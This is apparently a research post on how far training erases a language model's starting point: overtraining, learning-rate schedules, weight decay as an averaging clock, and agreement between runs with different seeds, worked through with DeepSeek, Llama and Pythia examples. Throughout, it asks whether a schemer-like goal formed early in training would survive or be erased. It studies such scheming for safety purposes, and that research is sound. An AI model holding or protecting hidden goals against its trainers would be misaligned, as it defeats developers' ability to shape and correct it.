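Developers who expect many people to use a model have a reason to train a smaller one for longer, because it costs less to run. Such a model is overtrained, meaning that a larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower loss with the same training compute. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. In the formula, its data term is only 0.032 nats and its size term is 0.173, so its limited size adds more than five times as much to its loss as its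 limited data does.

By the usual standard, this is close to loss convergence. Doubling the text again would lower the predicted loss by about 0.007 nats, or a third of one percent. But the curve never fully levels off, because each doubling removes about 22% of the remaining data term. Removing 90% of that term would take around 540 times as much text.

These numbers are rough. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants would give data terms of 0.14 and 0.07, about twice as large. Their runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is about thirty times the largest amount in the fit. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, tested how well the Chinchilla form predicts runs outside the range it was fitted to. On one large collection of runs, its error was about two and a half times as large for runs with more data, and more than three times as large for those farthest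 outside the range. Llama also used different text and a different tokenizer, which change the constants. The most reliable conclusion is that the small overtrained model stopped much closer to its floor than Chinchilla did.

A small data term is also weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose predicting one token in a million depends on whether the model understands that it is in training, and better understanding would lower the loss on those tokens by one nat. The average loss would fall by a millionth of a nat, thousands of times less than the 0.007 nats by which twice as much text would lower Llama's loss. A run could therefore look finished on the loss curve while the parts of the model that matter for scheming were still changing.

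### Tokens per parameter

The usual measure of how long a model trained for its size is training tokens divided by weights. This ratio is 20 for Chinchilla and 1,875 for Llama-3-8B. Most of the largest published models are harder to compare on this measure because they use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to just a few of them. The model therefore has far more weights in total than it uses on any one token.

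DeepSeek's models show how much this matters. The company describes two of them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and a later one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

| Model | Training tokens | Total weights | Tokens per total weight | Active weights | Tokens per active weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 | 70 billion | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 1,875 | 8 billion | 1,875 |
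| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 21 | 49 billion | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 284 billion | 113 | 13 billion | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 552 billion | 82 | 16 billion | 2,813 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained for almost exactly as long as the Chinchilla rule recommends if we count all its weights, but for more than thirty times that long if we count only the active ones. The count is even more ambiguous for V4.1-Flash, which has another 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory and uses only 8 billion weights per token when it reads a prompt. Depending on which parameters we count, its run had anywhere from 60 to 5,625 tokens per parameter.

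Whether to count active or total weights depends on the question. Active weights determine how much compute each training token takes, which is what the Chinchilla rule was about. Total weights are a better guide to how much the model can store, and may also be a better guide to how much data has shaped each part of it. In V4.1-Flash, the router picks 6 of 384 experts in each layer for each token, so a typical expert processes only a sixty-fourth of the tokens, or about 700 billion out of 45 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore look heavily overtrained by its active weights even though most of its weights were trained on a fairly modest amount of text.

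The ambiguity affects the estimated data term less. In the Chinchilla formula that term depends only on D, so it is about 0.024 nats for V4-Pro and 0.021 for V4.1-Flash, however one counts the weights. But nobody fitted the formula to models of this kind, and in laws that couple size and data, such as the one in *Skaling*, the two effects are harder to separate. Still, for runs that already use this much text, more of it would probably lower the loss only slowly.

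Tokens per parameter may be the wrong measure of how much time training has to select among models that perform equally well. Weight decay acts once per step, however many tokens the step contains, and its effect also depends on the learning rate. V4.1-Flash processed about 100 million tokens per step, so it trained on its 45 trillion tokens in roughly 447,000 steps. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposed that a very large run might have more than a million. By using larger batches, developers can train on far more text without giving pressures such as weight decay much more time to act.

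### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Springer and colleagues' results don't fit well with the idea that a model becomes more settled the longer it trains. They took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the same data. Their main example was OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always improved OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on a set of science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its results matched those of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining, and in OLMo-1B it began at around 2.5 trillion tokens.

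Those checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text. To avoid this, the researchers trained their own networks, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each network completed its own learning rate schedule, which ended at zero. The researchers then added random noise to the finished weights. For the same amount of noise, the networks with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. The same was true when the networks were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

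This explains why performance first rises and then falls. Early on, pretraining improves the model faster than it makes it fragile. Later, the improvements shrink while the fragility keeps growing, until more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. Larger changes to the weights make this happen sooner.

The result is a problem for the version of the low path dependence argument in which longer training slowly moves models toward flatter solutions. In Li and colleagues' analysis, label noise led to flatter solutions, which small changes to the weights damage less. But in Springer and colleagues' experiments, such changes did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, so the extra training wasn't slowly moving them toward flatter solutions.

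A network could reach exactly the solution that its inductive bias favours and still be easy to disturb, so this fragility doesn't show that these models were moving away from convergence. Springer and colleagues measured knowledge and skill, so it is unclear whether a model's motives, if it has any after pretraining, would become fragile in the same way. If they did, later training would determine more of the outcome after a long pretraining run.

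The effect may not apply to the largest models either. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the effect appeared in OLMo-1B. If the ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would need around 17 trillion tokens to show the effect. V4.1-Flash is above the OLMo-1B ratio if we count only its active weights, but far below it if we count all of them.

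### Loss from one model to the next

Frontier companies rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI recently did. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI measured 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

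*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

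Each point on such a curve is the end of a different run, with its own model size, data and methods, so a flat stretch doesn't show that training had converged. In the two worked examples above, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 and Llama-3-8B a loss of 2.02, yet Chinchilla stopped more than twice as far above its own floor. A company's losses could fall from year to year because its models were getting bigger, even if it trained each one almost to convergence, and they could stay flat even if it stopped every run early.

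OpenAI's models went through such a plateau. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the plateau was not a limit.

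Differences between runs probably also caused the later drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained a series of larger models. These changes could have caused the drop even if no single run came closer to its minimum than GPT-4 did.

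The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but unlikely.

If the figures are about right, the earlier models were well above the lowest loss that any model could reach. On this sample of code, GPT-4 was at least 0.15 above it, because a later model's loss was 0.15 lower. The gap includes the possible gains from a larger model, better data and better methods, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-4 would have improved with more steps of the same run.

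Anthropic followed with its own curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who in 2020 had advised stopping training early, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. To show how close even a pretraining run had come to convergence, a company would have to release different data: either the loss at many points in one run, or how much a finished model improved when trained on more text.

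## What do learning-rate schedules erase and what do they freeze?

Even a complete loss curve for one run would be hard to interpret, because its shape depends on the learning rate as well as on how much the model has left to learn. Developers vary the rate during a run according to a learning-rate schedule. The schedule can make an unfinished run look finished, and determines how much each part of the run contributes to the final weights.

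### Warm-up, constant phase and decay

Most schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak, because large steps at the start can make training unstable. Later the rate falls, and schedules differ in when and how far. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice for large language models as a cosine curve that lowers the rate to 10% of its peak by the last step. GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 were all trained with this schedule.

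Developers who use a cosine schedule have to decide in advance how long the run will be. Warmup-stable-decay schedules avoid this by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run. When developers want a finished model, they lower the rate quickly, commonly over about 20% of the run, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). To train for longer, they can return to a checkpoint from before the decay and continue at the full rate.

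*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a training run that combined the two plans. The learning rate rose to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until 28 trillion tokens. It then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value at 40 trillion tokens, and stayed there until the run ended at 45 trillion.

The reason for starting high and ending low is clearest in a bound for plain SGD on a bowl-shaped loss, which *Straight to Zero* quotes. At a constant learning rate η, after t steps,

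expected loss − lowest possible loss ≤ (1 − ημ)^t × (starting distance)² + ησ²

where μ measures how curved the bowl is and σ² limits the noise in the gradients. The first term is the remaining effect of the starting point. It shrinks with every step, and faster at a high rate. The second term is the effect of noise, which doesn't shrink at all unless the rate does. A run at a constant rate can therefore level off well above the minimum, and its loss will start falling again as soon as the developers lower the rate.

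### Why the loss curve flattens

Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and stays above that of a comparable cosine run, then drops sharply once the decay begins and often ends up lower. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing the loss surface to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Large steps carry the model quickly downstream but bounce it between the valley walls, while small steps let it settle near the river but barely move it downstream.

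The simplest case has two weights and the loss

L = γx²/2 − y

where x is the position across the valley, y is the distance downstream, and γ sets how steep the walls are. Each step adds η to y, so after many steps the model has travelled a distance Ση, the sum of all the learning rates so far. Noise keeps pushing x away from zero. For a straight river and d weights, Wen and colleagues proved that, approximately,

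expected loss = loss on the river after travelling Ση + (d − 1)ησ²/2

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Lowering η shrinks the last term in proportion, which produces the sharp drop. It also shortens the distance travelled per step, so the curve then flattens, however far the river still has to fall.

In V4.1-Flash's run, the last 5 trillion tokens were 11% of the text but contributed only 1.3 of a total summed learning rate (Ση) of about 90. If the river account is right, those tokens moved the model about as far downstream as half a trillion tokens would have at the full learning rate. A flat loss curve over that stretch would be weak evidence of convergence. The theory covers only regions where the slope along the river never reaches zero, so it describes runs that haven't reached a minimum.

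Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and compared the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the loss fell and then rose, as if the line crossed a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line.

Wen and colleagues also continued training models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters after the decay. They lowered the learning rate to get a finished model at 50 billion tokens, raised it again, and repeated this at 100 and 200 billion. The resulting models were about as good as models from separate cosine runs tuned for each length, so the decay at 50 billion tokens had not brought training near any limit. Raising the rate after a long cosine decay does more harm, and they suspect that so much time at low rates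 damages the model in a way that makes further training harder.

The schedule can outweigh a large difference in training length. In *Straight to Zero*, a model with 610 million parameters was trained on 80 tokens per parameter while its learning rate fell linearly to zero. It ended with a lower loss than a model of the same size trained on 200 tokens per parameter, whose learning rate fell only to 10% of its peak.

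Wen and colleagues think the valley comes from the nature of text. In their toy language, the model is given a city and has to predict the name of a resident. They proved that the loss is more sharply curved for cities with more varied names. The sharpness equals 1 − Σp², where p is the share of residents with each name. It is 0.5 for a city split evenly between two names, but only 0.02 if 99% of the residents are named Ken and the rest share one other name. Predictable facts therefore lie along the river, and the model learns them mainly in the high-rate phase. The decay phase mostly improves its probabilities where a text could continue in several ways. If a model's goals resembled facts in this respect, the decay would leave them largely unchanged, though the toy language is too simple to show that.

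Later tests support the shape of the valley more than this explanation of it. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) found the same dip and the same steady descent in a language model with 160 million parameters and in a small image classifier. The classifier doesn't predict words, so the predictability of words can't be the whole explanation. *AMUSE* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which updates restricted to the steepest directions didn't lower the training loss, while updates restricted to the flatter directions still did.

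Belloni and colleagues also discuss a rival account from Schaipp and colleagues, who noticed that a language model's loss curve closely matches a bound from the theory of bowl-shaped losses, which involves no river. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, build on that theory. They write the loss as roughly

L ≈ L* + r²/(2Ση) + noise terms

where L* is the lowest possible loss and r is a distance to the best weights. After an initial stretch, their formula fits the loss curves of a language model with a billion parameters closely. Here too, the term that measures real progress shrinks only as Ση grows. In V4.1-Flash's last 5 trillion tokens it would have shrunk by about 1.4%. The two accounts disagree about the shape of the loss surface, but both imply that a flat ending is what a low learning rate produces anyway.

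The decay phase may also reverse one of the biases that are supposed to select among models with equal loss. Theoretical work suggests that high learning rates favour flat solutions, but in both of Belloni and colleagues' networks, the loss surface around the model became sharper as the rate fell. If training selects for flatness among models with equal loss, the model at the end of the decay fits that bias less well than the model at the start.

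### How much of the starting weights survives

Weight decay gives a more direct measure of how far a run has moved on from its start. For any optimiser, the weight-decay step from the earlier two-weight example becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

where u is the update that the optimiser computes from the gradients. In AdamW, the standard optimiser for large language models, u is a running average of the gradient divided by the square root of a running average of its square. This makes every weight move by a similar amount, whether its gradients are large or small.

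Applying the rule T times gives

w_T = [∏ₜ(1 − ηₜλ)] w₀ − Σᵢ [∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎(1 − ηⱼλ)] ηᵢuᵢ

The factor in front of the starting weights w₀ is the product of every step's shrinkage factor, 1 − ηλ. Because ηλ is tiny, each of these is almost exactly e^(−ηλ), so the product is about exp(−λΣη), where λΣη is the cumulative weight decay. An update from partway through the run shrinks by the same formula, with the sum taken only over later steps.

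DeepSeek published everything needed to work this out for V4.1-Flash. Each step used 100.6 million tokens, and the decay coefficient λ was 0.1.

- The first 28 trillion tokens took about 278,000 steps, nearly all at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. After a small correction for the warm-up, their rates sum to 72.1.
- The cosine decay took about 119,000 steps at an average rate of 1.43 × 10⁻⁴, which adds 17.1.
- The last 5 trillion tokens took about 50,000 steps at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which adds 1.3.

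The learning rates sum to 90.5, so λΣη is about 9, and e⁻⁹ is about 0.0001. By the end of training, the contribution of the starting weights had shrunk to roughly 0.01% of its original size. An update made at 28 trillion tokens, just before the learning rate began to decay, kept about 16% of its original size.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that one can also read the update rule as an average. It is the same as

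w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−u/λ)

so each step mixes a small share ηλ of the newest rescaled update into the existing weights. The finished weights are then a weighted average of all the updates in the run, apart from the trace of the start. This makes it possible to calculate how much each phase of V4.1-Flash's run contributed.

| Phase of the run | Share of the tokens | Cumulative weight decay | Share of the final average |
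|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up and constant rate, to 28 trillion tokens | 62% | 7.2 | 16% |
| Cosine decay, 28 to 40 trillion | 27% | 1.7 | 72% |
| Constant low rate, 40 to 45 trillion | 11% | 0.1 | 12% |

The weights are roughly a moving average of past updates, reaching back about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At V4.1-Flash's peak learning rate, that is 38,000 steps, or 3.9 trillion tokens, so training replaced most of the weights' content several times during the constant phase. At the final rate, the average reaches back about 39 trillion tokens, but the run had only 5 trillion left, so most of the content already in the weights survived. If the run had happened to push the model towards some goal at 5 trillion tokens, only 0.04% of those updates would have remained directly in the final weights. If the push had come at 34 trillion tokens, halfway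 through the learning-rate decay, 58% would have remained.

This supports the low path dependence case, at least for differences that nothing in training restores. In the two-weight example, the difference a − b shrinks by exactly this factor, and a total of 4.6 was enough to remove 99% of it.

The calculation leaves out some of the model. DeepSeek uses AdamW for only a few of the weights. It trains most of them with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out each update across a whole matrix of weights, and applies the same decay to those. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no weight decay for the tables that turn tokens into numbers, the final layer that predicts the next token, or the model's large lookup memory. The calculation also covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning needs a separate one.

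### How long should the average be?

Nobody chose these figures in order to erase the start of the run. Developers set weight decay to get a low loss, so it matters what kind of averaging gives the lowest loss as runs get longer. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured this on hundreds of language models. They express the length of the average as a fraction of the run,

τ = B/(ηλD)

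where B is the batch size in tokens, D is the total number of training tokens and η is the peak rate.

The best value of τ falls as tokens per parameter grow, from about 1.0 at one token per parameter to 0.01 at 1,000. It follows a power law with an exponent of about −0.52, though that exponent alone would put the value at 1,000 nearer 0.03. The finished model should therefore average over the whole of a short run, but over only the last few percent of a long one at the peak learning rate. A few percent of a very long run can still be more text than all of a short one.

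With the warm-up and straight-line decay used in those experiments, λΣη is about half of 1/τ. A well-tuned run at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would therefore keep around a tenth of its starting weights, and a run at 1,000 would keep almost none. Developers who care only about loss will erase more of the early run the longer they train a model relative to its size.

For V4.1-Flash, τ was about 0.086. The optimal value under the power law is about 0.10 if we count all the model's main weights, but only about 0.016 if we count just the active ones. If the lower value is right, DeepSeek averaged over too much of the run. The comparison is rough because the law comes from AdamW runs on models that use all their weights for every token.

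*Power Lines* finds that the best λ for a given model and amount of text rises in proportion to the batch size, up to a point. A developer who doubles the batch and retunes λ will therefore usually get the same total decay in half as many steps. But many developers keep λ at the customary 0.1, so large batches could still leave weight decay too few steps to act.

In a follow-up study, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested whether finished models retain training text as the averaging view predicts. They measured each model's loss on every batch from its own training run, for models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Loss on early batches was about the same as on text the models had never seen. Loss was lowest on batches from a particular later stretch of training, whose position depended mainly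 on τ and the schedule.

In one experiment, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The finished model did best on text from just before the drop, even though its loss on new text kept falling afterwards. The averaging view predicts this, because updates at 1% of the peak rate hardly enter the average. The result affects which data developers should show a model last. But the averaging view alone overstated how well the models retained early text. To fit the curves, the researchers had to reduce the weight of early updates further, because an update also loses its effect when the rest of the network changes around it.

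### Weights can fade while their effects persist

A model can keep a skill after forgetting the text that taught it. Similarly, the function that old weights computed can persist after those weights are gone, because new updates keep rebuilding it. *Power Lines* concedes in a footnote that the averaging view ignores this. That view treats each update as independent, but each update depends on the weights at the time, and therefore on everything that came before.

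Suppose we change the two-weight example so that each weight counts only when it is positive. The model's output is then

max(a, 0)x + max(b, 0)y

where x is still the colour and y the form. This is a very simplified version of the on-off units in real networks. Start one run at a = 0.8 and b = −0.2. Because b is switched off, changing it slightly makes no difference to the loss and its gradient is zero. Weight decay shrinks b towards zero but never past it. Training raises a to nearly 1, and the model classifies by colour. A run that starts with the two values swapped classifies by form.

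Once λΣη reaches 9, only 0.01% of the starting weights remain in either run, just as in V4.1-Flash. Yet the two models still give opposite answers for an object whose colour and form disagree, and more training will never change that. A third solution, a = b = 0.5, has a lower weight-decay penalty because its squared weights add up to less, but gradient descent can't reach it from either start.

A goal could survive in a similar way. If the part of a network that encodes a schemer-like goal also helps the model do well in training, the gradient will restore that part whenever weight decay shrinks it. So a large λΣη rules out an early goal surviving only if training doesn't keep reinforcing that goal. Carlsmith's story, in which a schemer-like goal forms early and then locks in, assumes that training does keep reinforcing it.

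Some evidence suggests that the function a network computes settles on the same timescale as its weights. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, studied networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The theory they started from allowed equilibrium to take exponentially long, but their experiments suggested that the function reaches it much sooner, in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). They call this the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture. V4.1-Flash's constant phase lasted about seven such timescales. If the conjecture holds for models like it, that might have been long enough for the function to stop depending on its starting point, but the conjecture doesn't specify how many timescales are needed.

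Other results suggest that training never fully erases a language model's starting point. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random text to untrained transformers and found that each strongly favoured certain tokens, and that changing only the random seed changed which ones. With one seed, a model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens ranked the same token first for 10% of the inputs. Traces of these preferences persist through extensive training, and the researchers use them to tell apart models that differ only in their seed. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that text from models trained on identical data can reveal which model wrote it, even when the models differ only in their seeds.

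A slight preference for certain tokens is far from a difference in goals, but it does show that information about the starting weights can remain after those weights are gone. How much we can infer from these traces about a run like DeepSeek's also depends on how much cumulative weight decay the models went through.

### Three clocks for forgetting the start

The most systematic test of when training erases the influence of a network's starting weights used image classifiers. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets, a common type of image network, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They multiplied the random starting weights by 25 different scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and kept the rest of the training recipe fixed. If the finished networks' accuracy on new images still varied with the scale, the recipe had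 not erased the effect of the starting scale.

The main experiment combined the 25 scales with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for 6,250 runs of a nine-layer network. All started at a low learning rate of 0.001, which fell along a cosine curve over 300 epochs.

With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, the networks got more than 99.5% of the training images right at every scale. On new images, accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, with a gap of 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst scales. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap essentially the same, so neither fitting the training data nor training longer erased the effect of the starting scale.

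Changing the optimiser mostly closed the gap, which was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Weight decay wasn't the reason, because the Adam runs didn't use it. Under plain SGD, networks that started with larger weights also finished with larger weights, whereas the adaptive optimisers brought all the networks' weights to a similar size.

SGD could also erase the effect of scale with the right settings. With batches of 128, raising the learning rate to 0.01 left a gap of 23.8 points, and raising it to 0.1 left 8.1. Combining a rate of 0.01 with strong weight decay cut the gap to 0.3. A standard tuned recipe, with a rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it to 0.0 and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Larger batches generally made the effect of the start last longer. In networks with 56 and 110 layers, SGD left gaps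 of 24.2 and 20.4 points, but the problem at large scales was increasingly that these networks failed to learn even the training images.

Das and colleagues conclude that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how long a run has had to lose its dependence on the start. They propose three clocks, each of which adds up a different influence over the steps of a run:

- for batch noise in SGD, (1/b)Ση², where b is the batch size;
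- for weight decay, λΣη;
- for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, Ση.

A model with output abx, where a and b are weights, shows how training can preserve or erase traces of its initialization. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes a² − b², so its initial value is preserved throughout training. With ordinary step sizes, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to ab. Batch noise keeps g from settling at zero, so a² − b² keeps shrinking, but very slowly because η² is tiny. Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies it by about 1 − 2ηλ per step. Adam rescales the gradients of a and b separately, so their effects on a² − b² no longer cancel, and each step changes it by an amount proportional to η.

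The clocks explain the main results. If we ignore the cosine decay, low-rate SGD with batches of 128 reaches only 0.0007 on the noise clock after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a rate of 0.01, SGD reaches 4.7, and the gap drops to 9.7 points. On the weight-decay clock, the gap was still 17.4 points in runs that reached 0.94, but less than one point in runs that reached 4.7. When the researchers plotted sensitivity to the starting scale against the relevant clock instead of epochs, the curves for the five batch sizes roughly coincided.

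The noise clock is slow, which agrees with the analysis by Li, Wang and Arora, in which batch noise takes about 1/η² steps to determine which of several equally good solutions a network reaches. The weight-decay clock is more important for language models. V4.1-Flash reached about 9 on it, well past the point where the image networks stopped depending much on their starting scale. It reached 90 on the adaptive clock, the same order of magnitude as the image networks trained with Adam, though learning rates are hard to compare between such different networks.

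These results also affect the argument from volume, the claim that training mostly finds the functions that random weights most often produce. Das and colleagues found that the initial bias survived mainly in the recipes that generalised unreliably, while preferences that built up during training had replaced it in the recipes that generalised well. If that is true of large language models, we can learn less about what training produces by estimating how many random networks would be schemers than by studying what the optimiser and weight decay favour.

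It is uncertain how far the clocks apply to language models. Das and colleagues tested only image classifiers on one small data set, and they present the formulas as a way to organise their results, not as theorems about real networks. They also varied only one property of the starting weights, their scale. They averaged accuracy over ten seeds before comparing scales, so a gap of zero means only that the scale no longer affects average accuracy. Ten networks with the same starting scale could still have learned different things.

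## Do repeated runs of one recipe end up with the same model?

The most direct test of path dependence is to train a model several times with the same recipe and compare the results. The runs usually differ in their random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If path dependence is low, the finished models should behave alike, even on inputs unlike their training data.

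### Equal scores, different rules

Hubinger gave BERT as one example of high path dependence. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

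On new examples of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences that expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66%. Randomness affected one of the six broad categories of test sentence far more than the other five, on which the copies were reasonably consistent.

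Juneja and colleagues later examined the same 100 models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the models using the shortcut and those using syntax lie in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss. If so, batch noise might take impractically long to move a model from one rule to the other.

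Some of the variation between runs is measurement error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Correcting for the limited size of the test set reduced these to 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the smaller model's apparent variation was noise, while most of the larger model's was real. Noise of this size also can't explain a range of 66 points.

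Fine-tuning BERT is a short run that starts from a pretrained model, so it provides limited evidence about repeated runs of a full training recipe. Newer studies repeat pretraining itself.

### Repeating pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens.

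At each model size, the runs improved at about the same steps and reached similar accuracy. Their internal representations of grammar and meaning also developed similarly. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training.

The runs agreed less on individual answers. The researchers used Cohen's κ to measure agreement on multiple-choice questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small get many questions wrong, so part of the disagreement may come from near-guessing.

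The order in which models learn things seems to depend little on the seed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a similar result across six seeds for each of three network designs. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* counted it as evidence against path dependence that induction heads (circuits that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text) form at a consistent point in training across many models. But as Carlsmith warned, runs can agree because they all took the same path.

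Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured agreement more finely. They used five of the Pythia seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)]

where p and q are two models' probabilities for the next token s, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only if the models agree exactly. If one model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in held-out text.

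Agreement between the models rose and fell during training. For the first 16 steps, all the models gave every token about the same probability. Up to about step 256 they became much more alike, because they were learning how common each token is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

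The loss fell throughout, including while the models were moving apart. This is possible because a model's average loss is

loss = unpredictability of the text + KL(text‖model)

so a falling loss brings each model closer to the text but not necessarily closer to the other models. Two walkers who leave one village for another by different roads also get farther apart at first, although both are approaching the same place. If they both arrived, they would meet. But pretraining runs stop before they get there.

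The average also combines very different results for common and rare words. Runs agreed early and well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on infrequent tokens they ended up less alike than they were before training. Untrained models agree only because none of them has learned anything yet, so the drop in agreement means that each run learned something different about rare words.

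Agreement on rare inputs matters more for scheming, because a schemer would differ from an honest model only in unusual situations. But rare words are only loosely comparable to rare opportunities to seize power. The models were also small, and one of the five 410-million-parameter runs appears to be an outlier run from *PolyPythias*, which would understate the usual agreement at that size.

### How small a change can separate two runs?

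Seeds change everything about the start of a run at once. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for the smallest change that makes a difference. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both versions on identical batches with all other randomness removed. They then measured the loss barrier between the finished networks,

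barrier = max over α of [L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′)]

where w and w′ are the two sets of weights and α runs from 0 to 1. This is how far the loss rises along the straight line between them, compared with the loss at the ends. A barrier near zero suggests that the networks ended in the same basin.

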